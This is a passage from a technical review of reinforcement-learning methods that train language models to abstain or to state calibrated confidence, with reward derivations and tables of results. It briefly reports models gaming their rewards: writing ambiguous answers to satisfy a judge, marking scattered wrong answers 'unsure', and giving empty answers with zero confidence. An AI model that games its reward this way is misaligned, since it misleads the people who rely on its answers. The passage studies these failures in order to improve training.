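The two studies differ in several ways that could affect abstention. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions itself, without reasoning and with a 64-token limit. They also counted any response with a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, even if it contained a partial answer. In one of their examples, the model describes a database in some detail and then writes that it does not know the database's specific type.

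Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why other researchers' ternary rewards worked. The first is that GRPO has nothing to distort when the error penalty is one. That cannot explain why the results differed, because both studies used that penalty. The second is that the average-loss condition may not have held in the successful runs, particularly if the model used retrieved documents.

The published accuracies, measured on test questions from the same datasets, allow a rough check of this condition. With a penalty of one, the condition holds if the model would get fewer than half of the training questions right when answering all of them. An untrained model abstains on some questions, so we can only estimate a range for its accuracy by counting all abstentions first as wrong and then as correct.

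| Training data | Model | Untrained, range | After binary-reward training | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Llama | 39–45% | 56% | At first |
| NaturalQuestions | Qwen | 23–56% | 37% | Very likely |
| CRAG, no documents | Llama | 40–56% | 43% | Very likely |
| CRAG, no documents | Qwen | 31–52% | 35% | Very likely |
| CRAG, with documents | Llama | 49–57% | 60% | Borderline, then no |
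| CRAG, with documents | Qwen | 49–62% | 54% | Borderline, then no |

The condition very likely held at the start of both of Gao and colleagues' runs. For Llama, it could have stopped holding during training, because the model trained with a binary reward learned to answer 56% of the questions correctly. The result would then depend on whether the model's answers improve before it abstains on nearly everything. A model that has stopped answering gets almost no practice, so an early rise in abstention can prevent the improvement that would have made answering worthwhile.

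The explanation fits the results of Wei and colleagues if their models trained with retrieved documents, because the average-loss condition was then borderline at first and probably stopped holding as accuracy rose. It does not fit if the models trained without documents, because the condition then very likely held, yet Llama still answered 55% of CRAG questions and Qwen 34% when tested without documents. The explanation does fit the near-total abstention of their model trained with a rule-based grader, since a grader that rejects correct answers can create the average-loss condition by itself.

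Meeting the condition does not always make a model abstain on everything. The medical model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 2 met it but still answered 21% of the questions. On their logic puzzles, penalties of 10 and 20 both met it, but only the penalty of 20 led to complete abstention.

Those models, like Wei and colleagues' models, could reason before deciding whether to answer. The models that collapsed in Che and colleagues' experiments and in Gao and colleagues' pilot study had to decide immediately. Reasoning may give a model better evidence about which questions it can answer, so that it learns to tell them from the rest before abstention spreads to every question. None of these studies varied reasoning while keeping the reward and the questions the same, so this explanation is a guess.

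Che and colleagues argue that the risk is widespread because, in November 2025, at least 33 of the models on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard scored below zero with a penalty of one. They infer that training those models with the same penalty would at first push them toward abstaining. They assume, without testing it, that each model declines whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff. Their inference also applies to that benchmark's difficult questions, and a developer can choose an easier training set. By October 2026 the leading models scored well above zero on the revised benchmark, so a penalty of one would be less likely to make them abstain on everything, though a larger penalty still could.

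## Abstention rewards that depend on the question

A fixed ternary reward gives an abstention 0 whether or not the model could have answered the question. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 vary the reward by question, so that abstaining is rewarded on questions the model cannot answer and penalized on those it can. GRPO already samples several responses to every question, and the training program can use them to estimate how well the current model answers that question.

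### Estimating knowledge from a group of rollouts

The simplest estimate counts a question as solvable if at least one rollout in the group is correct. Gao and colleagues use it in KARL, their remedy for the abstention trap. R-Tuning applies the same test once, before training, whereas an estimate from the current group stays up to date and needs no extra sampling.

The test's weakness is that one lucky guess makes a question count as solvable. If all eight rollouts attempt an answer and each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the question counts as solvable 57% of the time. With four rollouts the figure would be 34%, and with sixteen 81%, although the model's accuracy per attempt is the same. *REIN* (2026), which applies the same test to sixteen rollouts, acknowledges that the estimated boundary depends on group size and sampling settings.

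How much this matters depends on how many questions lie in the doubtful range. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) checked this for Qwen3-4B on questions that require combining several facts. On the questions that passed the test, the model averaged 5.0 correct attempts out of eight early in training and 5.2 late in training. It got all eight right on about a third of them. Lucky guesses were therefore not typical in this experiment, but an average of five is still compatible with a minority of questions having only one or two correct attempts.

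### KARL's reward and its hidden threshold

KARL uses these rewards:

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct rollout | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct rollout | n/a | +1 | −1 |

In a solvable group, the reward is binary, and abstaining earns the same as an error. In the other groups, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer would.

The rule contains no explicit answer threshold, but we can derive one. Take a group of G rollouts in which k attempt an answer and the rest abstain, and let q be the chance that an attempt is correct. With a mean baseline:

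1. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Each abstention then lies 2k/G above the group mean.
2. If c attempts succeed, each abstention lies 2c/G below the mean. The average of c is k × q.
3. The expected advantage of abstaining is therefore (2k/G) × [(1 − q)ᵏ − q].

Abstaining is favored when (1 − q)ᵏ is larger than q. The threshold is the value of q at which the two are equal, and it depends on the number of attempts, k.

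| Group | Attempts | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rollouts, 1 abstains | 3 | 0.32 |
| 8 rollouts, 1 abstains | 7 | 0.20 |
| 16 rollouts, 1 abstains | 15 | 0.13 |
| 8 rollouts, 4 abstain | 4 | 0.28 |
| 8 rollouts, 7 abstain | 1 | 0.50 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation moves these values by at most three percentage points.

At q = 10%, abstaining has a positive advantage on average, even though more than half of the groups count as solvable. The advantage for a lone abstention is +2.65 when all seven attempts fail and −0.38 when one of them succeeds. The mislabeling does more harm when q is between 20% and 50%, where a model that mostly answers learns to keep answering, although most of its answers are wrong.

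The threshold also rises as abstentions become more common. On a question with q = 30%, training encourages answering while most rollouts answer, but encourages abstaining once most rollouts abstain. Whether the model learns to answer such a question can therefore depend on how often it abstains early in training.

### Training in two stages

KARL also delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first stage, half of the training questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, and the other half use KARL's reward. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions drove the abstention trap, but they produce no update under the binary reward because every response scores 0. The questions that use KARL's reward keep abstentions from disappearing. Halfway through training, the second stage begins, and all questions use KARL's reward.

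Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions. A simple text match detected abstentions, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded only the remaining responses. They separated the two steps because when a judge did both, the model learned to write ambiguous responses. These could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they did not.

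These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions:

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Static ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

KARL answered about 13 more questions per hundred than the ternary model. Of the extra answers, 60% were correct, so they were worth giving at an error penalty of one. KARL also avoided the ternary model's early collapse at all three batch sizes.

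### Did KARL preserve accuracy?

The paper says KARL reduces hallucinations while maintaining high accuracy. Whether this holds depends on which model KARL is compared with. The table shows KARL's accuracy minus each alternative's, in percentage points. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge multiple-choice science questions.

| Test set | Llama: untrained | Llama: ternary | Llama: binary | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: ternary | Qwen: binary |
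|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | +4.0 | +7.8 | −13.6 | +3.3 | +14.4 | −10.7 |
| TriviaQA | −3.7 | +6.5 | −8.9 | +2.0 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| BioASQ | +1.9 | +18.7 | −8.3 | −0.2 | +17.8 | −17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.7 | +8.1 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +3.6 | −0.4 |

KARL's accuracy stayed within four points of the untrained model's and was higher than the ternary model's on every test set. But it was always lower than the binary model's, which is the accuracy the same training can achieve when the model never abstains. On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained with KARL gave 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the binary model. That is a good trade when the penalty for a wrong answer is one, though it loses about a quarter of the binary model's correct answers.

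The comparison with the ternary reward is also less clear for Qwen. On NaturalQuestions, KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, while the ternary model got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong. Correct minus wrong is about 2 percentage points for KARL and 7 for the ternary model, because only 43% of KARL's extra answers were correct.

Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a different score, Rely, on which KARL leads here by 51.3 to 26.0. Rely equals (1 − U) × (1 − F) + U × T, where T is the share of correct answers, U the share of abstentions and F the share of wrong answers. An and Xu (2025) show in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* that this score can reward errors. On a test made up only of unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains scores 0, while one that answers half of them wrongly and abstains on the rest scores 0.25. More generally, replacing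 an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score whenever the model abstains on more than half of the questions. The ternary Qwen model abstained on 83%, so it could have raised its Rely score by replacing some abstentions with wrong answers.

### What the ablations credit

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama with parts of the method removed or changed. These results are for NaturalQuestions:

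| Variant | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARL's reward throughout, no first stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 22.0 |
| First stage with 25% binary questions | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% | 20.3 |
| First stage with 50% (full method) | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| First stage with 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% | 25.6 |
| First stage with 100% | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% | 11.0 |
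| First stage throughout, no second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 19.2 |

Without the first stage, KARL's reward produced almost the same result (first row) as the static ternary reward, which reached 34.9% correct, 53.6% abstained and 11.5% wrong. The improvement therefore came from the two-stage schedule, at least in combination with this reward. Gao and colleagues did not try the same schedule with a static ternary reward in the second stage, so we don't know whether KARL needs a question-dependent reward.

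The reward alone made surprisingly little difference, given that its threshold starts near 0.2 and the ternary threshold is 0.5. Perhaps Llama's chance of being right on most questions doesn't fall between those thresholds, so both rewards favor the same action. Alternatively, abstention may have spread from hard questions to easier ones through the model's shared parameters, as it did in Che and colleagues' experiments.

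With only binary questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. The second stage would have rewarded abstentions, but the model no longer produced any. The paper also claims that the second stage turns errors into abstentions without lowering accuracy, but in the last row, the model trained without that stage was eight points more accurate. Across the switching points tested, accuracy rose steadily with the length of the first stage.

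With groups of four rollouts, the model abstained on 56.8% of questions and got only 32.2% right. With eight, abstention fell to 40.6%. This fits the higher threshold for small groups, and Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the high abstention with four rollouts to solvable questions that the small sample misses. Going to sixteen rollouts should have lowered the threshold further, but abstention barely changed, at 42.2%.

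Finally, the method needs training questions that the model gets wrong. On a training set that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so abstaining almost never earned a reward. The trained model abstained on 0.5% of the NaturalQuestions test questions and got 51% wrong. Training on questions with about 10% initial accuracy worked as well as training on the standard set.

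*BAPO* (2026), a method for models that answer questions by searching, also suggests that the timing of the abstention reward matters. Its preliminary analysis suggested that rewarding "I don't know" by itself made models explore less. Early in training, BAPO switches this reward on only when the share of abstentions falls below a set minimum. Once accuracy levels off, it applies the reward fully, except on questions where the model's responses still vary a lot. BAPO also resamples groups that have no correct answer until a correct answer or an abstention appears, up to a limit. The extra samples give the model more chances to succeed, but also raise the chance that a lucky guess makes a question look solvable.

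### TIAR: adjusting the advantage

Pan and colleagues use more of the information in the group. Their method, TIAR, takes p, the share of attempts that were correct, and ignores the abstentions in calculating it. With rewards of +1 and −1, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average. Pan and colleagues derive an abstention reward from what a model avoids and what it forgoes by declining:

loss avoided − gain forgone = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

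The reward is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded, and −1 if all succeeded. They present it as a way to replace the ternary reward's fixed threshold of 0.5 with one that adapts to the difficulty of the question. But abstaining under the new reward is better when

1 − 2p > 2p − 1

which is true when p is below 0.5. The threshold has not moved. Under the ternary reward, abstaining already beats attempting by 0 − (2p − 1) = 1 − 2p. The new reward adds the same amount again and doubles the margin to 2 − 4p, so it strengthens the push in whichever direction the ternary reward was already pushing.

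Putting this reward directly into GRPO causes the coupling problem described earlier. In the group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, p is 0.25 and the abstention reward rises from 0 to 0.5. The correct answer's advantage falls from +1.89 to +1.26, partly because the group mean rises. That part is mostly harmless, because shifting the baseline doesn't change the average update. But the standard deviation also grows, from 0.66 to 0.79, which shrinks the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers from 3.02 to 2.53. A higher abstention reward therefore weakens the training signal that favors correct answers over wrong ones, and it does so on hard questions, where correct answers are scarce.

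TIAR avoids this by leaving the rewards at +1, 0 and −1. It calculates the usual GRPO advantages and then adds λ × (1 − 2p) to the abstentions' advantages only. λ sets the strength of this adjustment, is normally 1, and is separate from the error penalty. In the same group, the abstentions' advantages rise from +0.38 to +0.88 and the others don't change. A drawback is that the group's advantages no longer sum to zero, so the updates to text that all eight responses share no longer cancel.

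The next table shows how the methods treat a single abstention alongside seven attempts. Its entries are GRPO advantages calculated from the formulas.

| Correct attempts | Static ternary | TIAR | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +2.65 | +3.65 | +2.65 |
| 1 of 7 | +0.90 | +1.61 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 7 | +0.13 | +0.28 | −0.77 |
| 6 of 7 | −0.90 | −1.61 | −1.73 |

TIAR always agrees with the ternary reward about the direction. KARL reverses it on questions that the model gets right occasionally.

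### TIAR's results

The experiments show little difference between TIAR and the plain ternary reward. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Their main measure is abstention F1, which combines abstention precision and recall. They first tested the coupling problem by putting 1 − 2p directly into the reward. This lowered average accuracy, as predicted, but only from 67.07% with the ternary reward to 66.31%. F1 rose from 72.45 to 72.60.

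With the adjustment after normalization, TIAR gave Llama a higher F1 than the ternary reward did on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. If each dataset were a coin toss between the two methods, TIAR would have the higher F1 on at least 17 of 31 about 36% of the time. TIAR's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the ternary reward. The paper claims that TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in its table, which has one dataset per category, TIAR is alone in first place on one dataset for Llama and two for Qwen3-8B.

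All of these results come from one training run per setting with a fixed random seed, so the test of the strength setting is hard to interpret. Strengths of 0.5 and 1 performed about as well as 0, but Pan and colleagues report that performance collapsed at 0.3. On FreshQA, a question set that includes outdated premises, accuracy was 54% at strength 0, 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. They suggest that a small adjustment destabilizes training without giving enough of a signal. But nothing in the formula explains why 0.3 should be worse than both 0 and 0.5, and ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely cause. If so, this variation is much larger than the gains the paper attributes to the method.

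### FISCORE: agreement among answers

KARL and TIAR compare every attempt with a reference answer. An and Xu estimate confidence from whether the sampled answers agree with each other. In their method, FISCORE, the model first writes an answer and then "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. Training proceeds as follows for each question:

1. The model writes ten responses.
2. A small language model groups answers that have the same meaning.
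3. A response earns 1 point if its answer belongs to a group of at least five and it ends in "sure", or if the group is smaller and it ends in "unsure". Otherwise it earns 0.
4. A correct answer earns a separate accuracy reward, with four times the weight in the final setup. A third reward covers the format.

Each response therefore gets its own target. If six of the ten answers agree, the target is high confidence for those six and low confidence for the other four.

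The agreement reward encourages confidence in a wrong answer when the model gives that answer consistently. Suppose all ten responses give the same wrong answer, with nine saying "sure" and one saying "unsure". Only the "sure" responses earn the point, so GRPO gives the "unsure" response an advantage of −3 and each of the others +0.33. The accuracy reward cannot correct this, because it is 0 for all ten. KARL would reward abstaining in this group, because none of the rollouts is correct. If six responses instead share a wrong answer and the other four are right, the agreement reward favors "sure" for the wrong answer and "unsure" for the right one.

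An and Xu introduced the accuracy reward to stop the model from earning points by giving the same wrong answer repeatedly. When they removed it, Qwen instead abstained on nearly every question, because it could earn the full agreement reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking each one "unsure".

An and Xu also removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, because they found that such questions make the model abstain too rarely and add little to the training signal. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. With ten samples and natural logarithms, this cutoff excludes every question on which seven or more answers agree. The filter also removes most questions to which the model initially gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, so training rewards false confidence less often but also doesn't teach the model to recognize it.

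The FISCORE experiments used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on ParaRel, a set of questions about factual relations, with results averaged over three seeds. The evaluation score combines how well a model still answers the questions it knew before training with how well it abstains on the others. On ParaRel, FISCORE scored lower than R-Tuning, with 74.3 against 79.0 for Llama and 76.6 against 82.7 for Qwen. On the three datasets not used in training, it scored higher than every alternative. For Llama on TriviaQA, it scored 70.8, compared with 65.0 for the next best method and 49.5 for R-Tuning.

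These gains in reliability came with a drop in Llama's accuracy, from 37.1% to 21.7% on NaturalQuestions and from 65.3% to 52.4% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The score also has no category for questions that the model learns to answer during training, although accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%.

### Abstain-R1: questions with known gaps

The reward doesn't require an estimate of the model's knowledge if the training data marks which questions have no answer. Song and colleagues used unanswerable questions in their study of the hallucination tax and rewarded a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for naming what is missing. In one example, the model must find x² + y, but y is never defined. Declining is useful if the response also points out that y is undefined, but not if it asks about x.

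The reward has these terms:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any | correct format | +1 |
| Answerable | correct answer | +1 |
| Answerable | wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right explanation | +1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong or missing explanation | +0.3 |
| Unanswerable | any answer | 0 |

During training, a small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference.

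On an answerable question, abstaining earns less than a wrong answer, so a model that identifies a question as answerable should always guess, however low its chances of being right. This reward trains the model to detect flawed questions but discourages it from abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer. It therefore complements methods such as KARL but cannot replace them.

What matters instead is the probability u that the question is unanswerable. Suppose the model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and explains 80% of the gaps correctly. An abstention on an unanswerable question then earns 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 on average, and abstaining is better when

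0.86 × u − (1 − u) > 0.7 × (1 − u)

or when u is above 66%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, 45% would be enough. GRPO's normalization cancels some of these differences, so the values are only a guide.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 example responses, then with GRPO on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. They tested three penalties on Abstain-Test, their set of about 2,900 questions. A false refusal is an "I don't know" to an answerable question.

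| Reward for a false refusal | Break-even u | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false refusals | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | n/a | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 45% | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 58% | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 (Abstain-R1) | 66% | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

False refusals fell as the penalty grew, consistent with the calculation. The final model declined more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, which is over 200 times larger (68.1% versus 52.2%). But it also declined more of the answerable ones (about 20% versus 8.5%).

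Zhai and colleagues point out that false refusals rose by only 1.6 points over the untrained model while accuracy improved, but as with KARL, the untrained model is a lenient comparison. When they left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and falsely refused 0.5% of them. So teaching it to abstain lowered its accuracy by about ten points and accounted for nearly all of its false refusals.

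The reward for explanations modestly increased the share of gaps the model explained correctly, from 50.2% to 55.1%. The initial supervised training mattered far more, because a model that skipped it declined almost as many unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% of them. That training used the same kinds of tasks as Abstain-Test. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark from other researchers, the model's rate of declining unanswerable questions rose less, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

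Abstain-R1's penalty for false refusals also protects against a problem that *EchoSpec* (2026) found when training search agents. EchoSpec's reward gives +1 for abstaining on a question that the retrieved evidence cannot answer, 0 for abstaining on an answerable one, and −λ for most errors, where λ is the error penalty. With λ = 0.1, the agent should abstain on an answerable question only when it has almost no chance of being right. But GRPO cancels the size of the penalty in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and within 50 steps the agents were declining 61% to 79% of the answerable questions. Using a mean baseline instead restored control over the abstention rate. In Abstain-R1, abstaining on an answerable question earns less than a wrong answer, so training on the same kind of group pushes the model toward answering.

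## Training a confidence report instead of an abstain action

The collapse into total abstention can happen only if the model can choose to abstain during training. An alternative design removes that option. The model answers every training question and states its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Abstention happens only at deployment, when a program replaces an answer with "I don't know" if its confidence is below a threshold.

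The threshold is still λ ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the error penalty. At a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an answer with a confidence of 0.7 reaches the user. Raising the penalty to 4.5 raises the threshold to 0.82, and the program withholds that answer. This requires changing only one number in the program, and the model stays the same.

### Scoring a stated probability

The training reward must be highest, on average, when the model states its actual confidence. A reward based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, has this property. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence s and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so the reward is 1 minus the score.

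Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The honest 0.7 earns the most. If p is the true chance of being correct, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when s equals p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Some plausible scores lack this property. For example, if the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.58 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

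### Why accuracy needs its own reward

When the model states its confidence honestly, its average Brier reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest when the answer is right half the time. On a hard question with p = 0.3, an honest attempt receives 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 1. Whenever p is below one half, the model can increase its reward by answering worse and reporting low confidence.

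Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to 0%. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score.

The repair is to add a reward of α for a correct answer. Che and colleagues derive how large α must be. For any fixed confidence s:

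1. A correct answer earns α + 1 − (1 − s)².
2. A wrong answer earns 1 − s².
3. The difference is α − 1 + 2s.

Since s can be as low as 0, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence only if α is greater than 1. The added reward does not depend on s, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The table gives the expected total reward for an honest model.

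| Chance of being correct | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 1, greater accuracy still earns more, but the reward is almost flat near zero.

The repair does not work for the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a correct answer, this penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence approaches 0, so no fixed α can always outweigh it.

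### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, so the correctness weight is exactly 1, on the boundary of the condition above. Their proof that the most accurate answer earns the highest expected reward when confidence is reported honestly still holds, because that reward rises with p. But at a confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so a model that has fallen to zero accuracy and zero confidence gets no training signal to improve. The signal is also weak near 0. At a confidence of 0.1, a correct answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a plain binary reward.

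No RLCR run collapsed in this way. One likely reason is that the starting model was overconfident. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1.8 more reward than a wrong one, a stronger signal than a binary reward provides.

A small experiment tested the boundary more directly by having the model predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing up to five draws. The model could also answer −1, which was never correct, and report a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, it chose −1 on nearly every task. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34% right. On a real question set, even the logarithmic version kept an accuracy of 59.5%, so a flawed reward does not always lead to collapse.

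For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation or a KL penalty. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. To create real uncertainty, they had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence as a number.

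Two measures describe how good the confidence reports are. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by confidence. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. A confidence threshold works well only if both are good. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 has no calibration error, but any threshold would show all of its answers or none.

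In the table, "binary" means the model was trained on correctness in the ordinary way, then asked for its confidence. "Binary + classifier" adds a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first one is right. The last three columns average over datasets of a different kind from the training data, six for HotpotQA and five for mathematics.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error | Other data: accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
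|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Binary + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Binary + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
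| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training task by at most one point and greatly reduced calibration error. The binary model is a weak baseline for this comparison, since it was never trained to state a confidence and gave almost every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1. RLCR was slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA and clearly worse at ranking mathematics answers. In both cases, it ranked answers better than the classifier on unfamiliar data, and it did not need a second model.

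The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the binary model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results on other models were more mixed. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but with Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23. In both cases the ranking score was 0.58, so confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

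The calibration errors that remain on unfamiliar questions matter when setting a confidence threshold. The HotpotQA-trained model got 12% of SimpleQA right with a calibration error of 0.34, and 91% of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with an error of 0.30. A model can't be very underconfident when it is usually wrong, or very overconfident when it is usually right, so errors this large must come mostly from overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. The same threshold would let through too many answers on SimpleQA and hide too many on CommonsenseQA.

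### Why the report does not collapse

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence s is 2(p − s), where p is the probability that the model is right. If a model has a 95% chance of being right but reports 0.05, the slope is 1.8, so training strongly corrects the report. With an abstain action, by contrast, the gradient on the choice to answer shrinks as the model answers less often.

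Che and colleagues also trained a confidence report in the simulation where the abstain action had collapsed. They held the accuracy of the answers fixed, so the Brier score alone was enough to train the report. With the strongest signal, applying a threshold to the reported confidence produced answers to 44% of questions, close to the ideal 47%, and earned 97% of the best possible reward.

The training score must not depend on the threshold. When the score was constant for every confidence below a threshold of 0.750, the learned confidence moved to the threshold and stopped at 0.7499, because changing the confidence within that flat region did not change the reward.

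They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B on the same mixture of mostly difficult questions that had made the abstain action collapse. They used RLOO again and set the correctness weight to 2, safely above the boundary. They read the model's confidence with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, rather than having the model state it in words. The probe read these signals after the model had processed the question and before it wrote an answer.

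Coverage here is the share of well-known questions on which the model reported confidence above the threshold of 0.82. In the three 1.5B runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, while accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single 7B run, coverage rose from 0.42 to 0.98, and the final accuracy was 0.94 with a Brier score of 0.05. The 1.5B model trained with the abstain action had almost stopped answering well-known questions.

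These runs are good evidence that the report avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Che and colleagues do not specify which questions the accuracy figures cover. If the Brier scores were computed on the same questions, a constant confidence of 0.69 would have scored 0.21 in the 1.5B runs, slightly better than the trained probe. A constant 0.94 would have scored 0.06 in the 7B run, about the same as the probe. Much of the rise in coverage could therefore come from higher confidence on all questions as the model improved. They also do not report how many wrong answers passed the threshold. They conclude that the probe limited the results, since both models initially cleared the threshold on fewer than half of the questions they knew.

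Their immunity argument is also weaker when the model writes its confidence as text. The model samples the number it writes, so the training signal can weaken when it rarely samples the useful numbers. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident, with reports far from zero. Neither study trained a model to write its confidence with a correctness weight above 1.

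### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

The design depends on the reported confidence being informative about whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that in released models it mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

In the first phase of the experiment, the model answered a multiple-choice question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence, without being told that a decision would follow. In the second phase, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know." Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted both correctness and the later choice. The baseline was the probability that the model's output distribution gave to the chosen option, corrected for overconfidence.

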